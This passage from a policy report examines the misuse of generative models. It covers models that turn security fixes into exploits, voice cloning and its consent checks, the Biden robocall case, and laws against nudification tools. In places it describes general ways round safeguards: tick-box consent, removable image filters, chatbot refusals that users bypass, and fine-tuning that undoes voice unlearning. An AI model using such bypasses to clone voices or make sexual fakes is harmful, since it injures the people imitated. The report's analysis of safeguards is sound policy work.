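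Hardware requirements can extend the delay a little. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, far too many to run on an ordinary laptop, so many users have to rent computers from a company that could in principle notice an attack. But in August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best available models within a year.

### What defenders did with the time

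Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave access only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. GLM-5.3, which has comparable skills, was released in August, so defenders had an adaptation buffer of about four months.

However, finding a vulnerability protects users only once the fix reaches them. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six recent releases for roughly $1,000 each. A head start therefore helps most when software companies can deliver fixes quickly. If they can't, finding more vulnerabilities can give attackers more fixes to study.

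People can already make fake sexual images at home, so there is no comparable head start, and a potential victim can't install an update that stops someone from using their photograph. The rise in uploads after the release of Flux suggests that withholding a better image generator may still prevent some misuse.

### What open release offers

Many legitimate users would be worse off if developers stopped publishing weights. Mozilla cites a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that supplied them. Farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs on a phone without a signal, which a hosted service could not do.

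Open-weight models also let hospitals or law firms process confidential records on their own computers. The permanence of a release is another advantage for anyone who depends on the model. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, its customers lost access for weeks. A business running an open-weight model would not have lost access.

Releasing weights also benefits safety research. Xiao and colleagues could test whether unlearning survives fine-tuning because they had the weights of an open model. Outsiders can rarely run this kind of experiment on a hosted model, so they rely more on what its developer reports. Open models can also help defenders, including small organisations that might not qualify for a vetted programme. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge this, though they criticise the release of GLM-5.3.

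Supporters of open release can add that withholding weights imposes these losses on everyone but delays misusers by only a few months. Once a comparable model is available, withholding another does little to hinder misusers, and it leaves legitimate users with less choice and higher prices. Mozilla, which campaigns for openness, calculated in September 2026 that the best open model cost 60% as much as the leading closed model and scored only three points lower.

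The argument for delaying a release is that delay only postpones the benefits, while the harms of a release cannot be undone. If a company publishes a model six months late, legitimate users lose six months of its benefits. If it publishes a model that gives novices effective help with a serious attack, that help remains available for good. This argument is most persuasive for the first model to reach a dangerous ability and much less persuasive for the tenth.

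The two sides often have different models in mind. Publishing a speech model for te reo Māori or a program that recognises diseased leaves adds almost nothing to the risk of a cyberattack, because neither has hacking abilities worth withholding. The difficult cases are large general-purpose models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose ability to hack is hard to separate from their ability to program.

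## Evidence from voice cloning

Requests for help with hacking often look suspicious, but a request to a voice model may contain only ordinary speech. "I've had an accident and I need money" could be a line from a radio play, a message from a disabled person who uses a speech device, or the start of a fraud. A filter that examines only the words cannot detect whose voice it is, whether that person agreed, or what the caller wants from the listener, which are the facts that distinguish these cases.

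### How a model copies a voice

Recent voice models can imitate people whose voices were not in their training data. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (Kim, Kim et al., 2025) describes two designs that need only about three seconds of audio. Microsoft's VALL-E converts speech into a sequence of tokens and continues the sequence, much as a language model continues a text. Meta's Voicebox learns to fill in a hidden part of a recording, using the transcript and the remaining audio. The missing part has to match the rest, so the model learns to pick up a speaker's voice from the surrounding sound. To clone someone's voice, a user supplies a short recording and some new text, and the model generates the new speech as if it were a missing part of the recording.

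Cloned voices can be very convincing. Kim and colleagues asked 25 people to rate how similar pairs of recordings sounded on a scale from 1 to 5. Clones scored about 4.5 against the sample they imitated, while genuine recordings of the same person scored below 4. A clone also reproduces the sample's background noise and manner of speaking, which probably explains why it can sound closer to the sample than a genuine recording does.

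This design makes data filtering almost useless for protecting particular people. Kim and colleagues trained a version of Voicebox on recordings of about 7,000 speakers, then trained another from scratch without ten of them. They measured voice similarity with a program that gives genuine recordings an average score of 0.66 when they come from the same person and 0.09 when they come from different people. The first model's imitations of the ten speakers scored 0.708, and the second model's scored 0.687. A voice sample supplies what the filter removed, just as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered language models could use dangerous biology when the prompt contained it.

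A developer could instead build a model that cannot imitate anyone, but many people have good reasons to clone a voice. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) describes doctors who used the company's model to restore the voice of a young patient with a brain tumour, working from a video she had recorded for a school project. Other partners translated videos while keeping the speaker's own voice. Technically, a fraudster who clones a voice from an online video is doing the same thing.

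### Withheld models and their substitutes

Microsoft announced VALL-E in January 2023 without releasing it, and Meta also withheld Voicebox, but both companies published descriptions of how their models worked. Kim and colleagues, most of them at South Korean universities, used Meta's description to train their own Voicebox on 50,000 hours of English speech. On unfamiliar voices, their version scored 0.649 for similarity, and a speech-recognition program misheard 2.1% of its words. Meta had reported 0.662 and 1.9% for the original. A company that wanted to sell voice cloning could do the same, though few scammers could.

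OpenAI revealed less about its model, Voice Engine, which it first developed in late 2022 and which needs a 15-second sample. *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* explains that OpenAI limited the first launch, in September 2023, to ChatGPT's preset voices because the technology presented new risks. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that a small group of partners had been testing the model. The partners had to obtain the original speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial, and they could not let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI also watermarked the audio and monitored how the partners used the model.

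By then, other companies were selling similar tools. Two months before OpenAI's announcement, a magician in New Orleans had used ElevenLabs software to imitate President Biden. Usable substitutes therefore existed little more than a year after OpenAI built Voice Engine, and possibly much sooner. Withholding Voice Engine did not keep voice cloning from people who were willing to look for it.

Leaving voice cloning out of ChatGPT may still have prevented some casual misuse. ChatGPT had an enormous audience, and the surge of sexualised images on X showed the risk of giving a tool for imitating real people to users who had not sought one. Nobody has measured how many ChatGPT users would have cloned someone's voice if the app had let them, so this benefit is plausible but unproven.

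OpenAI has since relaxed its policy gradually. In December 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access to custom voices, but only for eligible customers. According to OpenAI's instructions for developers, in October 2026 customers still had to contact the sales team for permission to clone a voice from a recording, and each organisation could create at most 20 such voices. However, any developer using OpenAI's API can create a new voice from a written description, such as "a calm, reassuring adult voice", though OpenAI forbids descriptions that ask for a named person.

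This restriction is fairly well targeted. A business can still get a distinctive voice for its customer service line, but someone who wants to imitate a stranger lacks the most useful input, a recording. People who need a particular voice for a good reason lose out, including patients who want to sound like themselves.

### Consent checks at commercial services

A company that offers voice cloning to the public can try to confirm that the speaker agreed to it. In *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, published in March 2025, the American non-profit Consumer Reports tested six products by trying to clone an employee's voice from existing audio. It concluded that four of the six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning.

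| Company | What stood between the tester and a clone |
|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT, Lovo | A box to tick, or a similar declaration of the legal right to clone the voice |
| Descript | A recorded statement of consent, which the testers considered easy to evade |
| Resemble AI | Somewhat better safeguards than a declaration, but still imperfect |

The details come from IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). Two of the six services had a real barrier, and neither was reliable. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) reports that the testers easily cloned voices from publicly accessible audio on the other four, which had no technical check that the speaker had agreed. A tick-box gives the company grounds to ban a customer who lied, but it hardly slows someone already planning fraud.

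In evidence to the US Senate that May, Consumer Reports (2025) added that many of the services did not collect identifying information from customers who made clones. This makes the tick-box even weaker, because a company that doesn't know its customers' identities can do little more than close an account. The assessment measured how easily a tester could make a clone, not how often criminals used these services. Because a company can change its sign-up process in a day, some of the six may have improved since early 2025.

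OpenAI's current process is much stricter. The speaker has to record a fixed sentence giving OpenAI permission to create a synthetic version of their voice, and the request fails if they depart from the script. The voice in this recording must also match the sample. A clip of a stranger from social media will not contain the sentence, so the check should stop the simplest misuse. How well it stops a determined misuser depends on whether OpenAI can recognise a genuine recording, and the company publishes no detection rate.

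The check also excludes some people with an obvious claim to the voice. A patient who has already lost the ability to speak cannot read the sentence aloud, and an old recording, such as a video from a school project, does not contain it. OpenAI's early partners could help one such patient because doctors knew who she was and how they had obtained the recording. An automatic check doesn't have that information, so a company that wants to serve these patients needs staff who can review exceptions.

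In 2024 OpenAI also proposed a "no-go voice list" that would block clones resembling prominent people. This requires no honesty from the customer, and it might have stopped the imitation of Biden. But it could not protect everyone. Suppose that the software comparing voices wrongly matches two different people once in 10,000 comparisons, and that its errors are independent. The chance that an innocent customer matches at least one of n people on the list is:

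1 − 0.9999^n

If each comparison with a protected voice has a 0.01% chance of a false match, a list of 10 people wrongly flags about 0.1% of innocent customers. A list of 1,000 flags 9.5%, and a list of a million flags nearly all of them. The error rate is invented, but false matches increase with the length of the list at any rate above zero. A list can therefore cover presidents and film stars, but not the grandchildren whom scammers imitate.

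### The withdrawal of VibeVoice

On August 25, 2025, Microsoft released VibeVoice, an open-weight model that could generate up to 90 minutes of speech with as many as four speakers. The company removed the speech-generating code on September 5. In a notice in *VibeVoice* (2025), the project's public page, Microsoft wrote that it had discovered people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", but it did not describe the misuse or estimate how much there was.

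Microsoft withdrew the model too late to recover it. Users had put a backup online by September 4, before Microsoft posted its explanation, and within two days they were promising their own fine-tuning code. In August 2026, almost a year later, people could still download the larger version of the model from Hugging Face. That copy came from an earlier upload by another user, whom the person who posted it thanked.

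The withdrawal was also incomplete. Microsoft removed its code and the larger model, but its download page for the smaller model, *VibeVoice-1.5B*, was still online in August 2026. Removing the code from one place may have deterred people who could not find or install another copy.

Some of the planned safeguards depended on control that Microsoft had given up. In the documentation that accompanies the re-uploaded model, Microsoft describes an imperceptible watermark and a log of requests for detecting patterns of abuse. A private copy may still add the watermark, but Microsoft has no log of its requests.

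In December 2025, Microsoft released a smaller, faster version with a set of ready-made voices in an embedded format, partly "to mitigate deepfake risks", and asked users who wanted other voices to contact its team (Microsoft, 2025). Unlike the withdrawal, this restriction was in place before anyone could download the model. How well it holds up depends on how hard it is for users to add other voices themselves, and Microsoft gives no test results on this.

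### Making a model unable to imitate chosen speakers

Since filtering out a person's recordings does not protect them, Kim and colleagues developed a form of unlearning that teaches a model to respond differently to certain voices. Their method uses a quirk of Voicebox. If the model receives text but no voice sample, it reads the text in a voice that varies at random. The researchers took these random voices as the correct answer whenever the sample came from a protected speaker. For every other speaker, they continued to train the model to imitate the sample. They combined the two goals in one measure of error, which training tries to minimise:

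Total error = 0.2 × error on other speakers + 0.8 × error on protected speakers

Random voices are important because a predictable disguise would be easy to reverse. For example, if the model always raised a protected person's pitch, a user could lower it again.

The researchers protected ten speakers, using about 15 minutes of speech per person on average. They then tested the model on recordings it had not seen.

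| Model | Similarity to protected speakers | Similarity to other speakers | Misheard words, other speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1% |
| Retrained without the protected speakers | 0.687 | 0.643 | 2.3% |
| After unlearning | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.5% |
| After unlearning, then fine-tuning on 15 minutes per protected speaker | 0.735 | 0.303 | 4.2% |
| After unlearning, then fine-tuning on 1 minute per protected speaker | 0.162 | 0.226 | 4.6% |

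Unlearning reduced the similarity to 0.169, within the usual range for two different people, and hardly affected other voices. Human listeners agreed, rating the similarity of the protected speakers' clones at 1.28 out of 5, down from 4.44. These averages do not show how often a single attempt might still succeed. The method also worked on a person whose recordings were not in the original training data. For people who merely sounded like a protected speaker, average similarity fell only from 0.637 to 0.622.

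Unlearning made the model slightly worse at repairing noisy recordings and its random voices slightly less varied. It also required substantial training, 145,000 steps compared with 500,000 for the original model. Similarity to the protected speakers fell within the first tenth of the unlearning steps, and much of the remaining training went into recovering the ability to imitate everyone else. In a second experiment, a run of 10,000 steps also gave good results.

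Whether the protection holds depends on how much of the person's speech an attacker has. Fine-tuning on 15 minutes per speaker fully restored the imitation, while one minute did not. Kim and colleagues argue that even the successful attack did not undo the unlearning, because the model lost most of its ability to imitate other people. In their view, the attacker had built a new model for ten voices, which the attacker could have done with other software. That is a fair account of the model, but the attacker can use the person's voice either way.

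The method is therefore weakest for politicians and celebrities, whose speeches and interviews are easy to collect. It works better for private individuals with only a short clip online. But those people would first have to know that the model existed and give its developer many minutes of their speech, then do the same with every other developer. Kim and colleagues tested at most ten protected speakers at a time, so their results do not show whether the method would work for thousands. They also designed both the defence and the attack, and a more skilled attacker might need less audio.

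On a hosted service, this kind of unlearning could be a useful addition to a no-go list. But with an open-weight model, someone intent on misuse can download the version from before the unlearning.

### The Biden robocall

In January 2024 Steve Kramer, a political consultant, arranged for thousands of New Hampshire voters to get a call that imitated Biden's voice. The message urged them to save their vote for November instead of voting in that Tuesday's presidential primary. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined him in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024), which reconstructs the case from emails, payment records and interviews.

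Kramer wrote the script and emailed it to the magician at 8:57 on a Saturday morning. The magician made the recording with ElevenLabs' software, returned two versions 76 minutes later, and received $150. On Friday, Kramer had asked a company called Voice Broadcasting to place the calls. He later told it to display the phone number of a local Democrat who was campaigning for Biden, because he thought people would be more likely to answer a New Hampshire number. By 7:12 on Sunday evening, the company had made 9,581 calls.

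Separate investigations examined the audio and the calls. Pindrop, which sells voice-fraud detection, analysed the recording and concluded that it came from ElevenLabs' software, as its chief executive reported in *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall* (Balasubramaniyan, 2024). ElevenLabs suspended the account of the person who had made the recording, according to an unnamed source quoted in *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (Murphy, Metz and Bergen, 2024). The suspension could prevent further misuse from that account, but voters had already received the calls.

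The telephone records led to Kramer. An industry group that traces illegal calls identified Lingo Telecom as the first telephone company to carry many of the calls. Lingo said it had received them from Life Corporation, whose records pointed to Voice Broadcasting and its client. Kramer had told the magician that nobody could trace the call because he had disguised the number. Investigators traced it within about two and a half weeks.

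| Response | Date | Time after the calls |
|---|---|---|
| Pindrop names the likely voice software | January 25, 2024 | 4 days |
| Press reports the account suspension | January 27, 2024 | 6 days |
| FCC orders Lingo to stop carrying illegal robocalls | February 6, 2024 | 16 days |
| Lingo settles for $1 million | August 2024 | 7 months |
| FCC fines Kramer $6 million | September 2024 | 8 months |
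| Jury acquits Kramer of all criminal charges | June 2025 | 17 months |
| Federal court orders Kramer to pay three voters $22,500 in total | November 21, 2025 | 22 months |

The FCC fined Kramer for displaying a false number with intent to defraud and cause harm, not for cloning a voice. The fine was $1,000 for each of 3,000 calls it had verified, doubled because the offence was serious. The cloned voice helped show his intent, but he could have received the same fine for hiring a human impressionist. The FCC did not have to prove that anyone had stayed at home because of the call.

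The criminal case was less successful, and a jury acquitted Kramer of 11 charges of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate. *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden on all charges* (Ramer, 2025) reports his defence that the primary was a "meaningless straw poll" because the national party had not approved it, and that Biden was not a declared candidate. Kramer testified that he had wanted to warn people about AI. A voice service would have had to guess his intentions from a script submitted by someone else, without ever having dealt with him.

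Kramer has refused to pay either the fine or the $22,500, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The court also banned him from repeating the conduct anywhere in the country. The telephone companies were easier to influence because they depend on regulators and customers. Besides the $1 million, Lingo agreed to check its customers more carefully and follow strict rules for verifying caller ID. Voice Broadcasting and Life agreed to a plan for preventing similar messages, according to the League of Women Voters, which had sued both companies and Kramer.

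The response to the calls identified those responsible and changed how three companies operate. It came too late to protect the voters who received them, and its effect on other would-be offenders is unclear. The case was also unusually easy to investigate because it involved thousands of identical recordings of a famous voice, a national scandal and cooperative witnesses, whereas a single call to someone's grandmother usually leaves no recording for experts to analyse.

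### Why voice-fraud figures are weak

Scammers have used cloned voices to pose as relatives in distress, celebrities and politicians, according to Consumer Reports. The frequency of these scams is much harder to establish. Rahul Sood of Pindrop told Axios that the pace of such fraud and the believability of the voices had "fundamentally changed". Companies like his see many attempted frauds, but they sell protection against them, and their customers are not a representative sample of the public.

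Losses that victims report to the police or consumer agencies avoid this conflict of interest, but a fraud total that covers every kind of impostor does not show what share of them cloned a voice. Asking victims does not reliably establish that share either, because some may mistake a good clone for a human and others may later blame AI for a human impostor.

When cloning is rare, the second mistake can dominate the figures. Suppose that people report 10,000 calls from fake relatives, of which 500 involved a cloned voice. If 60% of the people who heard a clone recognise it as one, they report 300 cases. If 20% of the other 9,500 wrongly believe that they heard a clone, they add 1,900. The official count would then be 2,200, more than four times the true number among the reported calls. Meanwhile, many victims never report the fraud at all, so the count could still be far below the total for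 the whole population. (All of these figures are invented.)

A better count of frauds would still not show which restriction had failed. Investigators would also need to know whether the voice came from a hosted service that only asks users to tick a box, a stolen account on a stricter service or a private copy of an open-weight model. Pindrop could trace the Biden call because it had the audio and the software was one it could recognise. Without similar information about ordinary frauds, investigators cannot tell whether reported losses rose because of weak safeguards, more scammers or greater public awareness.

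### What banks, telephone networks and families can block

A cloned voice is useful to a fraudster only if someone accepts it as proof of identity. Some banks let customers confirm who they are by speaking, and in 2024 OpenAI urged them to phase this out for access to accounts. If a bank requires something other than a voice, even a perfect clone will not give a fraudster access to the account, whichever model produced it, including a private copy of VibeVoice. The change inconveniences customers who find speaking easier than using a password or an app, so the bank needs to offer an alternative they can manage.

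Telephone companies have information that a voice model lacks, such as which customer sent a call and whether that customer has the right to display a particular number. If Lingo had blocked Kramer's calls because of the false number, the voice's resemblance to Biden's would not have mattered. Companies can also refuse traffic from a careless network. When the FCC ordered Lingo to stop, it told other companies that they could block all of Lingo's calls if it failed to act within 48 hours. That threat is powerful, but carrying it out would also cut off Lingo's innocent customers. Verifying numbers does little to stop scammers who call from numbers they legitimately control.

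Someone who gets a desperate call from a relative can hang up and ring the relative's usual number, or ask for a word that the family agreed on in advance. Both checks work against human impostors as well as clones, without anyone having to judge whether the voice sounds real. People can easily forget these checks when frightened, which is why scammers press their victims to act at once. Calling back also works only if the listener can reach the supposed speaker, and few of the voters who heard Kramer's message could have phoned the president.

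## What laws and their enforcement have achieved

A fake nude can humiliate the person it depicts even when everyone who sees it knows it is fake. Banks can guard against cloned voices by no longer accepting voices as proof of identity, but no similar measure makes a fake nude harmless, so victims depend heavily on the law. Legislators can punish people who make or share these images, ban companies from offering the tools to make them, or require platforms to take them down.

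Punishments and removal duties clearly restrict use, but a ban on tools is harder to classify. It leaves the underlying image models as capable as before, but it works by limiting what people can get, just as withholding a model's weights does. If a nudification website closes, its users lose an easy way to make fakes, though the model behind the site may still be available to download.

| Jurisdiction | Making or sharing a fake of an adult | Offering the tool | Removing images |
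|---|---|---|---|
| EU | National criminal laws, which must cover harmful sharing by June 2027 | Illegal since December 2, 2026, unless the system has adequate safeguards | Platforms must act on reports of illegal content, with no fixed deadline |
| US (TAKE IT DOWN Act) | Publishing has been a federal crime since May 2025 | Not covered | Platforms have had 48 hours to act on a valid request since May 19, 2026 |
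| England and Wales | Sharing has been a crime since January 2024, and making or requesting one since February 2026 | The government planned a ban by the end of 2026 | The government has announced wider duties |

### Punishing people and removing images

The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers real intimate images as well as fakes. Its criminal part prohibits "knowingly publishing" such images without consent, according to Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan in *TAKE IT DOWN Act*. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for images of adults and three for images of minors. The Act also covers threats to publish, but it does not punish someone who makes a fake of an adult and keeps it private.

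Older English laws already covered fake sexual images of children. Since February 2026, anyone who makes a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or asks someone else to make one, also commits an offence, even if nobody else ever sees it. The police can therefore act before an image spreads, but private images are hard to discover. The police are most likely to learn of one when its maker shares it or when they search a device for another reason.

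The second part of the US Act covers platforms, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, began enforcing it on May 19, 2026. Platforms must give people a way to request removal of an image, then delete it and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request (FTC, 2026). The FTC also tells platforms to make it easy for victims to track their requests, for example by giving each one a confirmation number (*Take It Down Act enforcement starts now*, 2026).

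The law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) puts the penalty for platforms at $53,088 per violation. A platform that ignored 1,000 valid removal requests could therefore owe about $53 million, which should worry even a large company. But the duty to act on these requests applies to services that provide a forum for users' content, so it probably doesn't cover a nudification website that only sends the finished picture back to the customer.

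How much a removal helps depends on how quickly people view the image. Suppose that interest in a post halves every 12 hours. If the platform removes it t hours after it went up, the share of views prevented is:

Share of views prevented = 2^(−t/12)

If the victim finds the image after 24 hours and the platform takes 48 hours to respond, t is 72 and the removal prevents only 1.6% of the views. If the platform responds in two hours, t is 26 and the removal prevents about 22%. (The rate at which interest falls is invented, and an image that people keep finding through a search engine would lose viewers more slowly.) Even a late removal can stop an employer or a new classmate from finding the picture years later. But the victim has to discover the image first, and start again if someone posts an altered version that the platform does not recognise as a copy.

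The British government wants to spare victims some of this work. Digital Watch describes a plan under which content flagged once would disappear from every platform. Platforms would block attempts to upload it again through hash-matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of each upload with those of known images. The government would also issue guidance on when internet providers should block websites that refuse to comply.

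Removal duties and punishments both take effect after someone has made the image. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who helped lead its work on the EU ban, gave this as the main argument for targeting the tools. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) quotes a statement in which he said that victims had been left to seek a remedy after they discovered an image, whereas the ban would stop the abuse "at source".

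### What the EU ban prohibits

Until 2026, EU law dealt with deepfakes only indirectly, as violations of privacy and transparency, according to Euronews (2026). Seck and Maier (2026) point out in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* that the surge of images from Grok tested that framework. Legislators added the ban to the AI Act in July.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) forbids companies to sell or supply AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. A parallel ban covers systems that generate CSAM. Both apply to a supplier in two situations:

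- The system's intended purpose is to produce the forbidden material.
- The forbidden material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, users can get it without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

A nudification website falls under the first rule. A general-purpose image generator or chatbot falls under the second, so its developer can keep it on the market by adding safeguards. The Regulation's introductory text, which guides how courts read it, states that the ban should not prevent developers from building the technical ability to generate images. It also lists safeguards such as data cleaning, refusal training, filters on requests and outputs, and systems for detecting abuse. Some of these restrict what the AI can do and others restrict how it is used, and a developer may choose among them as long as the result is adequate.

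OpenAI and Google block requests for nudes of real people, but users can get around these blocks (Köver, 2026, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*). Under the Regulation, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. The supplier must also correct misuse that it observes or others report. A single successful bypass should therefore not make a chatbot illegal, but ignoring repeated reports could. The meaning of "sufficiently" unlikely remains unclear, and the European Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until January 8, 2027.

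For open-weight models, the condition about "significant technical modification" matters most. Users can remove a separate safety filter, such as the one in the first Stable Diffusion, with little technical work. A developer that relies only on such a filter may therefore fail the test, while one that has also filtered its training data has a better defence. If regulators read the condition this way, the ban will push open-weight developers to restrict what their models can do, even though it does not require this. The experiments on image generators suggest that filtering the training data would be only a modest obstacle to people who fine-tune the model.

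Before legislators adopted the ban, campaigners worried that it would make open-source developers responsible for what other people did with their models. In *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), AlgorithmWatch asked legislators to limit the ban to systems without adequate safeguards and to exclude pictures of people who do not exist. The final text does both. According to Köver, someone who deliberately strips the safeguards from an open model counts as the maker of a new system and is liable for it. This is fair to the original developer, but regulators then have to find a person who may have uploaded the altered model under a pseudonym.

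The ban also covers only exposed intimate parts and explicit activity, so it leaves out realistic pictures of adults in underwear or swimwear. That probably includes many of the bikini pictures that made Grok notorious. This limit leaves room for legitimate products, such as apps that let customers try on clothes, but it also means the ban does not cover a common form of humiliation.

The Regulation also bans using AI systems to make the forbidden material, but only by "deployers", which the AI Act defines to exclude people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The EU ban therefore restricts almost only suppliers. A teenager who uses an app at home to make a fake nude image of a classmate falls under national criminal law instead.

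### Penalties and enforcers

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. For most companies the higher figure is the limit, but the AI Act applies the lower one to small and medium-sized businesses. A nudification company with a turnover of €5 million would therefore risk at most €350,000. A large chatbot developer risks a much larger fine and is much easier to fine, so the penalties will probably most affect companies that already had some safeguards.

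National authorities do most of the enforcement. In Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates telecoms and energy networks, is responsible. Köver reports that it has received more than 40 new posts for its work on the AI Act. Ireland, where Google and Meta have their European headquarters, set up its AI office only five months before the ban. The Commission's own AI Office handles systems built into the largest platforms and search engines, so it would now handle a case like Grok on X.

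Individuals can complain to the authorities or go directly to court. This could help a victim who knows which tool someone used, but people can seldom tell from a finished picture which website made it.

### The first check of the EU ban

The EU's ban on AI nudifiers took effect on December 2, but nine of the ten most-visited nudification websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy that morning. Mantzarlis (2026) reported the count in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, an article in Indicator, which investigates digital deception. Similarweb, a web-analytics company, estimated that the ten sites received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide.

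Mantzarlis and his co-author, Benjamin Shultz, tested whether the sites had safeguards by uploading a photorealistic picture of a person who did not exist.

| Result of uploading the test picture | Sites, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Rejected it because of its content | 0 |
| Began to undress the person without payment | 8 |
| Showed a nude result for free | 6 |

Using artificial pictures was an ethical way to run the test, but it makes the results harder to interpret. The ban covers only identifiable real people, so a site that undresses an invented person has not broken it. The sites seem unlikely to recognise that a picture is artificial and treat real photographs differently, because their main safeguard appears to be a box or pop-up in which the user confirms that the person has consented. Under the Regulation's introductory text, systems of this kind should collect and demonstrate consent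 reliably, and the commercial voice-cloning services showed that a tick-box does neither.

Mantzarlis and Shultz conclude that regulators need either full access to how the sites process uploads or a legal way to test the sites with photographs that real people have donated for the purpose. Such tests would be quick and give direct evidence of a violation.

NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports the same count from research by Agora Digitale Transformation, a German think tank, for Green members of the European Parliament. This is probably the same audit, since the figures match and Shultz is a fellow at Agora. The one missing site was governed by Estonian law. It may have closed because an EU country could easily act against its operator, but one closure doesn't establish a pattern.

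The first-day count shows that the threat of a fine was not enough by itself. Operators had had since July to add real safeguards or leave the EU market, and most of the largest stayed. The count cannot measure how well the law works, because an authority has to identify an operator, gather evidence and hear the operator's side before fining it.

The October traffic figures will be useful later as a baseline. A fall in EU visits could have other causes, such as a change in search results, so researchers should compare it with the trend elsewhere:

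Effect of the ban = (EU visits after ÷ EU visits before) ÷ (other visits after ÷ other visits before) − 1

Suppose that by next October EU visits have halved and visits from the rest of the world have grown by 10%. The estimated effect would be 0.5 ÷ 1.1 − 1, a reduction of about 55%. Researchers would also need to add new sites to the list as they appeared, or they would mistake a move from old sites to new ones for a decline. Users who disguise their location to get around a block would cause a similar error, because their visits would be counted in another country's total instead of the EU's.

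Only about a sixth of the ten sites' visits came from the EU, so even perfect enforcement there would leave most of their business intact unless the companies that serve them stopped serving them worldwide.

### Lawsuits, closures and traffic

Authorities had tried to shut down individual tools before the EU ban. In August 2024 the city attorney of San Francisco sued the operators of 16 nudification websites under state and federal law. By June 2025 his office reported that ten had gone offline or were no longer accessible in California. That is a substantial result for one city lawsuit, though a site that blocks visitors from California can still serve people elsewhere.

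Overall traffic did not fall. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports that ten of the leading sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. Users most likely moved to the sites that remained. Traffic might also have grown faster without the lawsuit, but there was no comparable group of sites beyond the reach of American courts to check this against.

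Worldwide visits to the ten most popular sites were almost four times as high in October 2026. The two lists may contain different sites, so the real growth could be smaller. Still, nothing in the figures suggests that the lawsuits and new laws of those years reduced demand.

On October 3, 2025, Italy's data protection authority banned Clothoff, a website that makes fake nude images, from processing Italians' personal data, according to MLex's *Clothoff fake nudity AI tool banned from using Italian users' personal data* (2025). That month, the site's main domain had 1.98 million visits worldwide, more than twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025. Italy's order did not stop the site from growing, but we cannot tell from worldwide figures whether Italians stopped using it.

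The best evidence on what happens after a closure comes from MrDeepfakes, a forum for fake sexual videos. It shut down in May 2025 after a company that provided an essential service cut it off. The US Congress had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act about a week earlier. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* examines three other forums where people share pornography. It uses activity in the sections for other genres to estimate what would have happened in the sections for fakes of real people without the shutdown and the new law. Sharing of fakes and requests for them both increased.

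That design is much stronger than a count before and after, because the other sections should capture changes that affect a whole forum. However, the closure and the passage of the Act came too close together for the researchers to separate their effects. Three forums also cannot represent everywhere that MrDeepfakes users might have gone, and some users may have given up. The increase elsewhere is clear evidence that some activity moved, but it does not prove that the total stayed the same. The increase also came a year before the 48-hour rule for platforms, so it does not measure that rule's effect.

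The Next Web reports that US authorities have also seized websites that host deepfakes. A seizure immediately removes the existing collection from its usual address, which helps the people depicted. Its effect on the number of new fakes depends on how many users find another forum, and the experience with MrDeepfakes suggests that many would.

### The companies that nudification sites rely on

Operators of nudification sites can hide their names and move between countries, but they need other companies to reach customers. Indicator found in late 2025 that five of the top ten sites used Cloudflare, which protects websites and speeds them up, and that six let visitors log in with a Google account. Meta ran at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 nudification tools on Facebook and Instagram between September 10 and the publication of Indicator's article.

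Meta had already blocked searches for words such as "nudify" and sued one company for advertising these tools, but as Marsh notes, Indicator's research found that the problem remained widespread. Suing one advertiser does little when others can buy the same space. Meta reviews and sells every advertisement, so rejecting all advertisements for these tools in advance would probably have prevented more misuse than a lawsuit. In December 2026 Mantzarlis again found advertisements on Meta for the platform behind one of the ten sites, and the sites still relied on Cloudflare and Google.

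Reports disagree about whether app stores have kept out nudification apps. Offlimits (2025), a Dutch organisation that works against online abuse, found no apps in Apple's or Google's store made specifically to create nudes, and concluded that the companies had apparently banned them successfully. Indicator wrote at about the same time that nudification tools often had apps in both stores, and the Commission considers app stores one of the main routes to these tools. All three could be right if operators advertise their apps as ordinary photo editors, since a search for apps made to create nudes would miss them. Offlimits easily found nudification websites, because a Google search immediately returned pages that reviewed and recommended them.

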